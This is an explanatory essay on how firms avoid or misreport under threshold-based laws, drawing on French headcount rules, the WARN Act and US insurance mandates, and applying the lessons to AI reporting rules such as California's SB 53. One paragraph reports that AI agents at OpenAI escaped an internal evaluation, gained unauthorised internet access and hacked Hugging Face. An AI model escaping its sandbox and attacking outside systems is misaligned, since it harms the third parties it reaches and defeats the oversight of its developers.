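# How Firms Avoid Event-Triggered Rules, and What It Means for AI Oversight

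## What event-triggered rules are and how firms can respond to them

An event-triggered rule is a legal rule whose duties begin only when a defined event happens or a count reaches a set level. One much-studied French rule requires a company that reaches 50 employees to set up a works council and share profits with its staff. A company with 49 employees can avoid both duties by not hiring anyone else.

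Event-triggered rules appear in labour, tax, environmental and workplace-safety law, and legislators have begun to write them into AI laws. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI systems to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Any such rule gives a firm close to triggering it a reason to change its actions, their timing, what it calls them, or what it tells the regulator. Economists have measured these responses for decades in the older fields. AI rules are too new for such measurements, so predictions about how they will work rely heavily on evidence from those fields.

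Legislators accept the weakness because the alternatives also have drawbacks. A duty on everybody would fall on corner shops as well as multinationals, and a duty that officials impose case by case leaves firms unsure of their obligations. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. In their examples, US businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue fall below one test for federal wage-and-hour record-keeping, while banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. A reporting duty also limits expense, because a firm bears the cost of a report only when there is something to report. The preamble of SB 53, which AGORA's *California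 SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, gives "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold imposes a sharp cutoff on risks that mostly vary continuously, and that a rule that needs a number will use what people can measure, even where that is a poor proxy for the danger.

### The parts of a trigger

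The trigger is the full test for whether a duty applies, and the threshold is only the number in that test. To see the other parts of the test, suppose a company with 50 or more employees must notify the labour inspectorate within 15 days of learning that accidents at one of its sites have put three or more workers in hospital in a single month. The inspectorate then visits the site and publishes its findings.

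| Part of the trigger | In the invented rule | Response that exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Companies with 50 or more employees | Staying under; relabelling employees as contractors |
| What counts | Workers whom an accident puts in hospital | Relabelling |
| Unit | One site | Splitting |
| Time window | One month | Timing |
| Level | Three workers | Staying under |
| Reporting clock | 15 days from learning of the third case | Not looking |
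| Who sees the event first | The company | Not reporting |
| What follows from a report | An inspection and a public finding | None in particular: this part supplies the motive |

Statutes differ on each of these parts, and the differences determine how easily a firm can avoid the rule. One difference is what counts toward the threshold. A US Clean Air Act permit programme cited by Bommasani and colleagues covers facilities that emit, or have the potential to emit, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year in some industries and 250 tons in the rest. Because potential emissions count, the owner of a large plant gains no advantage if it merely happens to run at half capacity. The unit matters as much. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This kind of clause, called an aggregation rule,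 adds related entities or events together before the threshold is applied, so firms have much less reason to set up a subsidiary to avoid the rule.

A time window can greatly soften a rule. Since 2020, many duties tied to headcount under French law begin only after a company has spent five consecutive years at or above the threshold, and one full calendar year below it resets the count to zero (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*, for France Stratégie, a French government policy institute). The starting point of a reporting deadline can also soften a rule. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. This is fair to a firm that could not have known sooner, but it also means that a firm that never discovers an incident never has to report it.

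The firm that must report an event is usually the first to see it, and sometimes the only one. Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting a firm decide alone whether a law covers it, and cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a case where this can lead to "widespread null compliance". When such a firm files nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether the law doesn't cover the firm or the firm has ignored the law. With a second source, meaning evidence from someone other than the firm, the regulator does not have to rely on the firm alone. Under the invented rule, hospital admission records would be one such source.

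### The same parts in AI law

AI laws have their own terms for these elements. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer adjusts by training the model on data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and legislators use it to measure scale. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Under the law, a company that trains a model above this threshold is a frontier developer.

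An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Release means making the model available to people outside the company. The term for this in SB 53 is "deploying" a model, which excludes giving it to an outsider mainly for development or testing. Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model inside the company, whether or not the model is later released.

The order of these stages limits what a trigger can do. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns the results of evaluations only once the model exists, and the effects on the public only after release. A law triggered by harm to the public therefore cannot require the developer in advance to take care over its training data. During internal deployment, the developer may be the only one able to see what the model does.

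### Five responses

A company can avoid the invented rule by keeping its headcount at 49. If many companies do this, a graph of company sizes shows bunching, an excess of firms just on the unregulated side of the threshold.

Splitting and timing suit a company that is already too big. A company with 80 employees can split into two legal entities of 40. An employer planning a large layoff can dismiss people in batches, spaced far enough apart that no batch reaches the number at which the WARN Act, a US law on mass layoffs, requires advance notice. In both cases the total stays the same, but less of it falls within any one legal entity or time period.

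Relabelling, or reclassification, means changing how an event is described so that it doesn't trigger the rule. A company might take on its fiftieth worker as a contractor, or a hospital might record a patient's night on a ward as "observation" and argue that the patient was not admitted. Whether this works depends largely on how the legislature worded the definition and on who has to be persuaded.

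Underreporting means failing to report an event that meets the definition, or reporting it late or incompletely. Not looking means avoiding finding out whether such an event has happened. A company that keeps no central record of injuries may never learn that a third worker went to hospital this month, so it has nothing to report and perhaps no violation to admit. If the law punishes only companies that knew about the event, penalties for failing to report do little to deter not looking and may even encourage it.

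Firms can also comply. Mikayelyan and colleagues adopt a classification from an interview study of the heads of small and medium-sized French companies. Some firms gave up on hiring, some got around the threshold (for instance by dividing the company into subsidiaries), and some crossed it and kept growing. So a firm near a threshold is not necessarily trying to avoid it.

### Real responses and reporting responses

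A firm makes a real response when it changes what it does, and a reporting response when it changes only what it records or tells the regulator. A company that employs 49 people when it would otherwise have employed 60 has made a real response, because eleven people work somewhere else or not at all. A company that employs 53 people but writes 49 on a form has made a reporting response, because its workforce hasn't changed.

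Several of the five responses can be either a real change in conduct or a change only on paper. An employer that actually spreads a layoff over six months changes when people lose their wages, while a subsidiary that exists only on paper doesn't affect who works where. Not looking doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the firm does change its conduct by monitoring less, but it benefits from the empty record that results.

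The two kinds of response look identical in a firm's own filings, which has led to a large disagreement about France. French tax returns show far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen concluded that companies had refused to grow, and estimated the welfare cost of the regulations at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if real wages could fall freely. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recounted the workforce from payroll records and found that the spike at 49 disappeared. Employers must file these records for each worker and face heavy fines for errors.

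The right policy depends on which reading is correct. If firms really do stay smaller, the threshold reduces employment and output, and a government might raise it or phase the duties in. If firms mostly underreport their headcounts, the jobs exist without the required works councils, and the sensible remedy is to check declared headcounts against payroll data. The payroll evidence deserves more weight, because the other reading relies on headcounts that employers reported themselves, with little risk in misreporting them. But it does not rule out a small real effect, since Mikayelyan and colleagues, who also prefer payroll data, find slightly more companies than expected with between 30 and 50 employees.

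Tax economists met the same problem earlier. The reported incomes of rich American households rose after the tax reform of 1986. In a 2002 summary of his research for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Joel Slemrod concluded that most of the rise came from timing and from shifting income, for example from the corporate tax base to the individual one, rather than from people working more. He places the timing of transactions at the top of his hierarchy of responses. We would expect this if firms and households choose the easiest response first, because moving a sale by a few weeks is much easier than changing how much they sell.

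### Avoidance, evasion, error and legal gaps

Four different situations look the same to a regulator because in each one it receives no report. Two of these are lawful avoidance, in which a firm arranges its affairs so that it does not meet the trigger, and unlawful evasion, in which a firm meets the trigger and conceals the fact. A regulator can respond to evasion with inspections and penalties, but it can address avoidance only by redrawing the trigger.

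Whether a response is lawful is a separate question from whether it is real. An employer that spreads a layoff over several months has made a real change, but it still breaks the law if an aggregation rule adds the batches together and it gives no notice. A company that rewrites a worker's contract may change only how the work is described, yet it acts lawfully if the worker meets the legal definition of a contractor.

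Firms commonly make honest mistakes when the count is difficult. Until a reform in 2019, a French company had to calculate its full-time-equivalent workforce each month, and its duties took effect once that figure had exceeded the threshold for 12 months out of the previous three years. Askenazy and colleagues found signs that some managers or employees believe the duties begin at 51 employees, when they begin at 50. Clearer instructions would correct such mistakes, while fines would mostly punish firms for being confused.

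Error and evasion produce different patterns in the data. Askenazy and colleagues found that only 10% to 20% of companies, whatever their size, declared exactly the headcount in their payroll records. But the share declaring too few employees rose sharply around the threshold, from about 50% to 70%. Carelessness alone should not cause a jump at the point where firms begin to benefit from reporting fewer employees.

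An incident can fall outside a reporting rule even when the firm has done nothing to avoid the rule. In the summer of 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped from an internal evaluation, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions on its own, such as running commands on a computer.) Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI had made the hack public anyway. It then asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Both steps suggest that OpenAI was not using the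 law's definition to avoid scrutiny.

At least part of the gap comes from how the bill was drafted. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists, among the changes to the bill, a narrowing of some categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". Companies can influence how such categories are defined. OpenAI's leadership had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Still, lobbying over a law's text differs from avoiding the law once it is in force, and the two have different remedies.

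Gaps in a rule can also open without any change to its text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall below SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. Better algorithms are enough to explain this. Kaplan credits them with most of the recent growth in capability, and a developer that gets more capability from each operation can end up below a compute threshold without trying to.

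## Staying under a headcount threshold

A firm that stops hiring at 49 employees gives up the profit that more workers would have earned it. This pays only if the rule would cost the firm more than that profit. Suppose a rule costs every firm with 50 or more employees €30,000 a year, and each worker beyond the forty-ninth adds €2,000 a year to profit until the firm reaches its ideal size, the size its owner would choose without the rule.

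| Ideal size | Extra profit from growing past 49 | What remains after paying for the rule | Size the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | €2,000 | −€28,000 | 49 |
| 57 | €16,000 | −€14,000 | 49 |
| 64 | €30,000 | €0 | 49 |
| 65 | €32,000 | €2,000 | 65 |
| 80 | €62,000 | €32,000 | 80 |

Firms that would ideally have 50 to 63 workers would lose money by crossing the threshold, so they stop at 49. At 64, the owner breaks even and might do either. Economists call such a threshold a notch because the total cost of the rule jumps there instead of rising gradually. The arithmetic would be the same for a threshold in revenue, in the number of workers dismissed or in the computing power that goes into an AI model.

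In the example, firms would cluster at 49 workers, none would have 50 to 64, and the number of firms at each size from 65 up would be normal. A rule that made every worker more expensive would also lead large firms to employ fewer people, and the number of firms would be below normal at every size above the threshold. Much of the argument about the French rules is over which kind of cost they impose.

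### Measuring bunching

To measure bunching, economists have to estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule. They usually fit a smooth curve to firms far from the threshold and extend it across the sizes near the threshold. Mikayelyan and colleagues, for instance, used French firms with 12 to 150 full-time-equivalent workers but left out those between 30 and 70, whose size the rule might have affected. Their curve is a power law, in which the number of firms with n workers is proportional to n^(−β). It is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

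Excess mass is how many more firms are below the threshold than the curve predicts, and missing mass is how many fewer are above it. If firms only moved from one side to the other, the two would be equal. The width of the gap also gives an estimate of the rule's cost. An economist who saw that the gap in the example ends at 64 and knew that a worker adds €2,000 could calculate the €30,000 cost without seeing any firm's accounts.

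In real data, the effect of a threshold is harder to measure because employers evidently tend to round their headcounts. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, pooled French records from 1994 to 2000 and counted 9,916 firms with 49 employees, 4,140 with 50 and 3,097 with 51. They also counted 9,486 firms with 40 employees and only 7,575 with 41, although the main French thresholds were at 10, 11, 20 and 50. A rule that began at 41 would seem to cause bunching at 40 even if no firm had responded to it. Rounding to 50 also fills part of the gap that a rule at 50 creates.

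When several rules share a threshold, a spike in the number of firms just below it doesn't show which rule they are avoiding. Some French firms also lost subsidies or tax exemptions on reaching 50 employees, so staying small may have been a way to keep a benefit. Errors in headcount data can also hide avoidance, so a smooth graph is weak evidence that firms aren't avoiding the rule. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) plots its model's predictions with errors about four times as large as those estimated for France, and the break at 50 employees is almost impossible to see.

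### What the French rules cost

Besides the works council and profit-sharing, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a health and safety committee and follow a costlier procedure when dismissing ten or more people. Nobody can add up the cost of these duties directly, because much of it is managers' time, so Garicano and colleagues inferred it from the sizes firms chose.

They started from a model in which people differ in managerial talent. The most talented run large firms, the less talented run small ones, and the rest work for wages. They added a tax on labour that only firms with 50 or more employees pay, part of it fixed and part growing with the workforce. Some firms then stop at 49 employees. Larger firms hire fewer people, which pushes wages down. Small firms benefit because they pay the lower wages but not the tax.

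The team fitted the model to tax records, mainly those of manufacturing firms in 2000. The number of firms rose above the power-law line from about 46 employees, dropped sharply at 50, and from about 59 followed a parallel but lower line. The drop to the lower line implies a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated fixed cost was negative, equivalent to a saving of about 94% of one worker's annual pay, which surprised the economists. They suggest that the record-keeping the rules require may help firms run better. Together, the two estimates mean that a firm reaching 50 employees takes on costs of only about a fifth of one worker's annual pay, and each further hire adds 2.3% of a wage.

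The 2.3% tax estimate depends on how quickly extra workers become less productive as a firm grows. Firm sizes alone aren't enough to estimate that rate in the model, and the values Garicano and colleagues tried gave taxes from 0.7% to 5.9%.

Their estimate of the loss to the whole economy depends on how far wages can fall. If wages can fall freely, workers absorb much of the cost and almost nobody loses a job. The loss is then 1.3% of GDP, nearly all of it the cost of compliance, which they count as pure waste. Only 0.02% of GDP is lost because people work in the wrong firms. If minimum wages and unions let wages fall only 70% as far, about 140,000 jobs disappear and the loss rises to 3.4% of GDP.

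Garicano and colleagues defend counting compliance as waste by pointing out that wages do not drop at the threshold. If workers valued councils and committees highly, they might accept lower pay in firms that have them. This is a reasonable check, though the economists concede that works councils may have wider benefits that individual workers would not consider. The estimated loss also differs between versions of the paper. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2013) put it below 1% of GDP with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones. In the later version, the 3.4% estimate falls to about 2.5% if firms can replace workers with machines.

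Gourio and Roys argue that most of the cost of reaching 50 employees comes once, when a manager first learns the rules, consults lawyers and sets up the committees. This would explain why some firms have exactly 50 employees, which is puzzling if having 50 raises a firm's costs every year. A firm that has already paid has little reason to avoid 50 later. Among all firms, 2.40 times as many had 49 employees as had 50, but among firms that had previously exceeded 55, the ratio was only 1.47. In their model, the cost is about one year of an average employee's wages when the firm first crosses the threshold, plus a payroll tax of 0.04%.

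On this estimate, abolishing the rules would raise output by 0.27% if the number of firms stayed the same, and by 0.02% to 0.03% if it could adjust. Garicano and colleagues reply that firms that had 50 or more employees within the previous five years still often stay at exactly 49 from one year to the next, which a purely one-off cost would not explain. The true cost may well be partly one-off and partly recurring. But the two teams disagree less about misallocated labour than their headline figures suggest, because both find that it causes only a small loss when wages can adjust. The large figures come from treating compliance as waste and from the unemployment that rigid wages cause.

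### If the peak is only on paper

Both teams relied mainly on tax returns, which show a peak at 49 employees that is absent from payroll records. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compared the two sources firm by firm for 2002 to 2015 to see how employers misstated their size.

Unusually many firms that really had 50, 51 or 52 employees declared 49, as did some firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Random errors in the payroll count would not explain this pattern, because they would also make unusually many firms with 48 employees seem to declare one too many, and the data contain no such spike.

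Firms also acted on the simple headcount they had declared in their tax returns, although the duty to hold works-council elections depends on the full-time-equivalent workforce, which weights part-time staff by their hours. The share of single-site firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but not when the full-time equivalent did. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time-equivalent workers had sent the authorities no election report.

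Misreporting works because few people can check the headcount a firm declares. The figure becomes public through the commercial courts, but employees and outside unions could not see the contracts and hours they would need to calculate the legal headcount. An auditor could see them, but only a works council could appoint the auditor, so firms without a council avoided this check. Askenazy and colleagues describe a company that claimed to have had 49.98 workers in November 2004. An auditor later counted 50.31 for that month, and France's highest civil court settled the matter in 2017.

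Garicano and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They cited heavy fines, 2,190 inspectors, and signs that firms near the threshold really do adjust, for example by investing more per worker. Askenazy and colleagues have the better evidence on this point. They answer that taxes do not generally depend on the declared headcount, so a false figure costs the firm nothing, and that inspectors look for undeclared workers, not wrong totals. France's statistics office also regards the figure as unchecked and of mediocre quality.

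Their finding also weakens some of the evidence that firms actually limit their headcount. Both earlier teams found that firms with 49 employees are unusually productive, as one would expect if able managers were keeping their firms small. But a firm that has 53 workers and reports 49 will also seem to produce 8% more per worker than it does.

A better defence is that Garicano and colleagues report similar cost estimates using payroll data. The estimates are similar because they depend mainly on the lower line above 50 employees, not on the spike. This would support the 2.3% estimate if the rules alone explain why the line is lower, but that is harder to establish than a spike at exactly 49.

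A firm can join the peak by misreporting its headcount instead of limiting its hiring. Suppose the firm in the worked example would ideally have 60 workers. If it hires all 60 but writes 49 on the form, it keeps the extra €22,000 in profit and avoids the €30,000 cost. When firms do this, the size of the peak depends on how easily they can misstate their headcount, and an economist who treats the peak as lost growth will overestimate how many jobs abolishing the rule would create.

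The rules still cost owners money. Askenazy and colleagues find that firms declaring 50 or more employees earn about €1,100 less profit per employee than those declaring 40 to 49, or about €55,000 per firm. Works councils and profit-sharing explain some €40,000 of this, part of which goes to employees rather than being lost. Firms on the two sides of the threshold grew by similar numbers of workers. Under-declaring also seems to be mostly a delaying tactic, since ten years later firms that had done it were almost as likely as others to be above 50. These comparisons cannot prove that the threshold does not affect growth, because firms that under-declared had been growing faster beforehand.

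Payroll records are still consistent with a smaller real response. Mikayelyan and colleagues estimate that France had about 4,370 excess companies with 30 to 49 workers in an average year from 2015 to 2022. If they had all grown to at least 50 workers, France would have had 15% more companies of that size in 2018. Companies just below the threshold also grew a little less often. Of those with 46 to 49 workers in 2015, 39% had reached 50 three years later, compared with 48% of those with 56 to 59 that had reached 60. Both results are consistent with a rule that discourages growth well before 50 workers. However, the first assumes that company sizes would otherwise follow a power law, and the researchers note that other economic forces could cause departures from it.

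### Evidence from the United States and Italy

An older American threshold provides stronger evidence that firms actually stay small. Federal law required employers with eight or more workers to join the unemployment insurance system, and new members usually paid a payroll tax of 2% to 3%. In 1954 Congress lowered the threshold to four workers. *Distortionary Consequences of Size-Based Mandates* (Barrueto-Silva, Tuttle and Uribe-Castro, 2026) compares the states where this change took effect with the roughly half that already covered employers that small. In the newly covered states, the share of employers with four to seven workers fell by about three percentage points relative to the other states, and the share with three or fewer rose by nearly as much.

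Misreporting is an unlikely explanation. The counts came mainly from a federal form that all employers filed and that did not determine whether they were covered. Employers also had no reason to keep hiding workers once Congress extended coverage to practically all private employers from 1972. Yet the newly covered states still had visibly more very small firms than the other states in the mid-1980s.

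The response varied with how easily a business could operate with fewer workers. Barrueto-Silva and colleagues found that retailers and service firms shrank to three or fewer workers, while manufacturers mostly did not, perhaps because a factory's machinery needs a minimum number of people. Some manufacturers that had apparently limited their size to stay under the old threshold of eight grew. The study could not measure the effect on total employment precisely.

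The best-known American threshold today comes from the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which requires employers with at least 50 full-time-equivalent workers to offer health insurance or risk a penalty. Garicano and colleagues put the penalty at $2,000 for each employee after the first 30, so a firm that offers no insurance could owe $40,000 when it hires its fiftieth full-time worker.

*The Employer Penalty, Voluntary Compliance, and the Size Distribution of Firms* (Mulligan, 2024) draws on a survey of 745 small businesses. It found that the distribution of business sizes changed little between 2012 and 2016 except among businesses with 40 to 74 employees, where the change was closely related to whether they offered insurance. Mulligan estimates that between 28,000 and 50,000 businesses nationwide were keeping themselves below 50 employees. *Employer Mandates and the Impact on Hiring* (Becker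 Friedman Institute, 2018), a summary of the same research, gives a central figure of 38,000 businesses with about 250,000 fewer jobs in total, or six or seven per business. These national estimates are rough because they are based on only 745 replies. The 250,000 jobs are also not necessarily a net national loss, since other employers may have hired some of those workers.

The act also has an hours threshold. Employers need to offer insurance only to people who work at least 30 hours a week, so a firm well above 50 employees can save money by cutting workers' hours below 30. Dillender, Heinrich and Houseman (2016) estimate in *Effects of the Affordable Care Act on Part-Time Employment* that the act pushed 500,000 to 700,000 people in retail, accommodation and food services into short-hours jobs they had not wanted. This is at least twice Mulligan's figure for missing jobs, although the two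 are not strictly comparable. A study that looked only for bunching at 50 employees would miss this response.

Italy is the standard example of a small effect. Italian law long gave workers in firms with more than 15 employees stronger protection against unfair dismissal, and critics blamed the rule for the country's many tiny businesses. Garicano and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that Italian firms just under the threshold grew more slowly, but that the effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes was relatively small. Studies of Portugal, Sri Lanka and India gave similar results. Garicano and colleagues suggest that overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or errors in the headcounts may be responsible. These small effects are also a reason to be cautious about generalizing from the French peak, particularly since much of it may be misreporting.

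### How small yearly responses add up

Slower growth below a threshold can have large effects without leaving a spike. Imagine 1,000 firms, of which 200 are large and 800 small. Each year 2% of the small firms become large and 8% of the large ones become small, so 16 firms move in each direction and the totals stay the same. Suppose a new rule deters one in five of the small firms that would have become large. In the first year about three fewer firms grow, which hardly anyone would notice. But the shortfall builds up until the number of large firms settles at about 167 instead of 200.

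*Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) sets out this argument in general form. Let q be the probability that a small firm becomes large in a given year, h the probability that a large firm becomes small, and p the share of would-be crossers that the rule deters. The share of large firms settles at q/(q + h) without the rule and at (1 − p)q/((1 − p)q + h) with it. An economist who can estimate p from how firms move near the threshold can therefore work out the distribution that would exist without the rule. In a fuller model, where size changes continuously, the rule lowers the number of firms by the same proportion at every size above the threshold, so a graph of firms just around the threshold would miss most of the reduction.

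Jysmä and colleagues tested the idea on a Finnish tax rule that depended on capital rather than headcount. From 1973 to 2009, firms that reported more than €50,500 a year in depreciation on equipment and buildings could owe payroll tax at a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher. Using records of all Finnish firms, they estimate that the rule reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18%. The shortfall extended to firms at more than eight times the threshold. After the rule was repealed, the distribution of firms closely matched the one they predicted from pre-repeal data, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

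They also estimate that the rule made the affected firms about 10% smaller in employment, capital and value added. A standard before-and-after comparison of firms above and below the line shows almost no effect, because it treats firms that the rule had deterred from crossing the line as unaffected. Those firms were below the line before the repeal and moved above it afterwards. The correction for this assumes that the deterred firms had been, on average, like all the others below the line. If many were just under it, or had only trimmed the depreciation in their accounts, they would have been larger than assumed and the 10% would be too high. The 18% figure is safer because it does not rest on this assumption.

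The Finnish work is also relevant to the dispute about France, because a barrier to growth could explain why payroll data there show slightly too many firms across a wide range of sizes below 50 employees, but no peak at 49.

### Remedies

France's PACTE law of 2019 introduced the five-year waiting period to make firms less afraid of crossing a threshold. The wait protects a company whose workforce rises briefly to meet a large order, and it gives a growing company time to prepare.

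The law also creates a new way to avoid the rule, because one full calendar year below the threshold restarts the count. If the firm in the worked example whose ideal size is 70 stays there and pays for the rule, it makes €12,000 a year more than at 49. If it spends four years at 70 without any duties and then one year at 49, it averages €33,600 a year more than at 49, before the cost of dismissing and rehiring 21 people. That cost would deter most firms, but a firm that can drop below 50 on paper avoids it. While the bill was before parliament, opposition deputies warned of avoidance strategies spread over several years and proposed a three-year period, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. On the same figures, two years at 70 and one at 49 would still bring an average gain of €28,000 a year. A true five-year average would work better, because four years at 70 and one at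 49 average almost 66 employees.

The law has had no visible effect on growth so far. Mikayelyan and colleagues found that companies grew faster after 2020, but growth did not increase more at those with 30 to 50 workers than at others. A strong job market probably explains the faster growth. Their data end in 2022, before a company that first reached 50 workers in 2020 could have completed its five years, so any effect would have come from what managers expected.

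The gap in the tax returns, however, has narrowed. In 2017, 38 companies declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49. By 2022 the figure was 52, still well below the 90 or slightly more that a smooth distribution would give. The researchers suggest that the five-year rule may have made managers less anxious about declaring 50, or that companies may have started copying the official headcount that the social security agency has sent them each year since 2018. The ratio had already reached 45 in 2019, before the five-year rule took effect, which suggests that the official headcount explains at least part of the change. Sending companies a headcount also gives up much less than suspending their duties for five years.

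Phasing in duties by size reduces the cost of each step. Suppose a legislature replaced the €30,000 duty at 50 employees with three duties of €10,000 each, at 50, 70 and 90. Firms with ideal sizes of 50 to 54, 70 to 74 and 90 to 94 would then stop just short of a threshold. With one firm at each ideal size, the single duty would prevent 120 hires, while the three smaller duties would prevent only 45. France's PACTE law moved partly in the other direction. It simplified the system by grouping most duties at 11, 50 and 250 employees, and it raised the threshold for several from 20 to 50. This spares companies with 20 to 49 workers but makes the step at 50 larger.

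Rules can also phase in duties. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government explained that a company must exceed 50 employees for 12 consecutive months before it has to widen the powers of its staff council, and then has another year to do so. Such a delay helps most if the cost recurs every year. If the cost is mainly one-off, as Gourio and Roys estimate, the delay postpones it without making it much smaller. The French reforms do not show how well phasing in duties works, because the government changed the thresholds, the waiting periods and the counting method at about the same time.

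A headcount rule also needs to stop companies from moving workers out of the count. French courts can find that several companies form a single "economic and social unit", whose employees then count together for the staff council and for profit-sharing. Mikayelyan and colleagues found no surge in companies joining or forming groups as their headcount approached 50, and they see this aggregation rule as one reason. But the excess of companies with 30 to 49 workers was larger among members of groups (24%) than among independent companies (13%). Garicano and colleagues also found a smaller break at 50 when they added subsidiaries together, which could mean that some owners had divided their businesses.

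French labour law counts agency workers, and outside staff who have worked on a company's premises for at least a year, toward the company's headcount in proportion to the time they were present. A company therefore gains little by replacing employees with agency workers. It can gain more by sending the work to another firm's premises, and earlier research on French industry from 1984 to 2003 found that companies used subcontracting to stay under thresholds while their business grew. Mikayelyan and colleagues found no unusual use of interns, apprentices or subsidised jobs near the 50-employee threshold, but they had no suitable data on outsourcing.

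## Splitting and timing layoffs to avoid notice duties

A rule on layoffs is easier to avoid than a rule on headcount. An employer can choose when to lay people off and can do it in stages, whereas avoiding a headcount rule means staying small year after year. The main layoff rule in the United States is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. It requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing, so that workers can look for jobs or retrain while they are still paid.

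### What triggers the duty

The Act applies to a business with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. It also applies to a business with at least 100 employees, including part-timers, who together work at least 4,000 hours a week, not counting overtime. The Act counts as part-time anyone who averages fewer than 20 hours a week, and also anyone who has worked for the employer for fewer than six of the previous 12 months, even full-time. If a company hires 60 people in January and dismisses them all in May, none of them counts toward the threshold.

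The notice duty applies to plant closings and mass layoffs, both defined by how many people lose their jobs at a "single site of employment" over 30 days. A plant closing occurs when an employer shuts a site, or a distinct unit within it, and at least 50 people lose their jobs. A mass layoff is any other cut in which at least 500 people lose their jobs, or at least 50 if they make up at least 33% of the site's workforce.

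| Employees at the site | Smallest mass layoff that requires notice | Condition that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 workers |
| 150 | 50 | 50 workers |
| 180 | 60 | 33% |
| 600 | 198 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 330 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 500 workers |

An employer with 180 people at a site can dismiss 59 of them without notice, because 59 is 32.8% of 180, just under the 33% threshold. If it dismisses one more, it owes notice to all 60. It would also owe notice to the 59 if they made up the whole packing department and it had shut that department down, because the percentage doesn't matter in a plant closing. Keeping two or three packers on would not remove that duty. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), the Labor Department's rules on the Act in the Code of Federal Regulations, counts a unit as shut down once its work has effectively stopped, even if a few employees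 remain.

Counting by site leaves out many layoffs. A retailer that closes 200 separate shops with 40 employees each puts 8,000 people out of work and owes none of them notice under federal law. The Act also excludes retirements, resignations and dismissals for cause, as well as layoffs of six months or less and cuts in hours of half or less. Few people would object to an employer avoiding the rule by paying volunteers to leave. If it needs to cut 60 jobs and 15 people accept, the remaining 45 dismissals fall below the threshold.

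The duty does not apply to strikes, or to the end of a temporary project if the workers knew when they were hired that the job was temporary. An employer may give shorter notice after a natural disaster or a business setback it could not reasonably have foreseen. A company trying to raise money to keep a site open may delay notice if it reasonably believes the news would scare off lenders or customers. An employer that shortens or delays notice must still give as much as it can and explain why.

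The Labor Department cannot sue to enforce the notice rules, so enforcement depends on workers, their unions and local governments going to court. An employer that loses owes each worker back pay and benefits for every day of missing notice, up to 60 days. A judge may reduce the sum if the employer acted in good faith, but cannot stop the layoff.

### Adding rounds together

Suppose an employer with 150 people at a site dismisses 45 in March and another 45 in May. Neither round reaches the threshold of 50, but the Act adds together rounds at the same site within any 90-day period. Together they are a mass layoff, so the workers in both rounds should have had 60 days' notice. The May dismissals can therefore put the employer in breach over the March ones, which seemed lawful at the time.

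The employer has a defence if it shows that the rounds had "separate and distinct actions and causes" and were not an attempt to evade the Act. It might prove, for example, that it lost a customer in March and that a fire destroyed its warehouse in May. The burden of proof is on the employer, which makes sense because it holds the board papers and budgets that would show why managers made the cuts. The defence is not available for rounds within 30 days of each other, which count as one layoff.

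A worker may still not know enough to bring a claim, because the claim can depend on what happened to other workers. Someone dismissed in March has no particular reason to find out who lost their job in May. The Employment Law Report, a law firm's blog, describes a case in which 194 people lost their jobs at Vanderbilt University. Whether they had a claim depended entirely on how the university had treated 279 others, none of whom had sued.

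The aggregation rule also makes splitting more expensive. Suppose the employer has no further use for any of the 90 workers. Keeping them all through a 60-day notice period costs 5,400 days' pay. If only the 30-day window existed, the employer could dismiss 45 at once and the rest 31 days later, at a cost of 1,395 days' pay. Because of the 90-day rule, it has to keep the second group for 91 days. That costs 4,095 days' pay, which is still less than the cost of giving notice, but by a much smaller margin.

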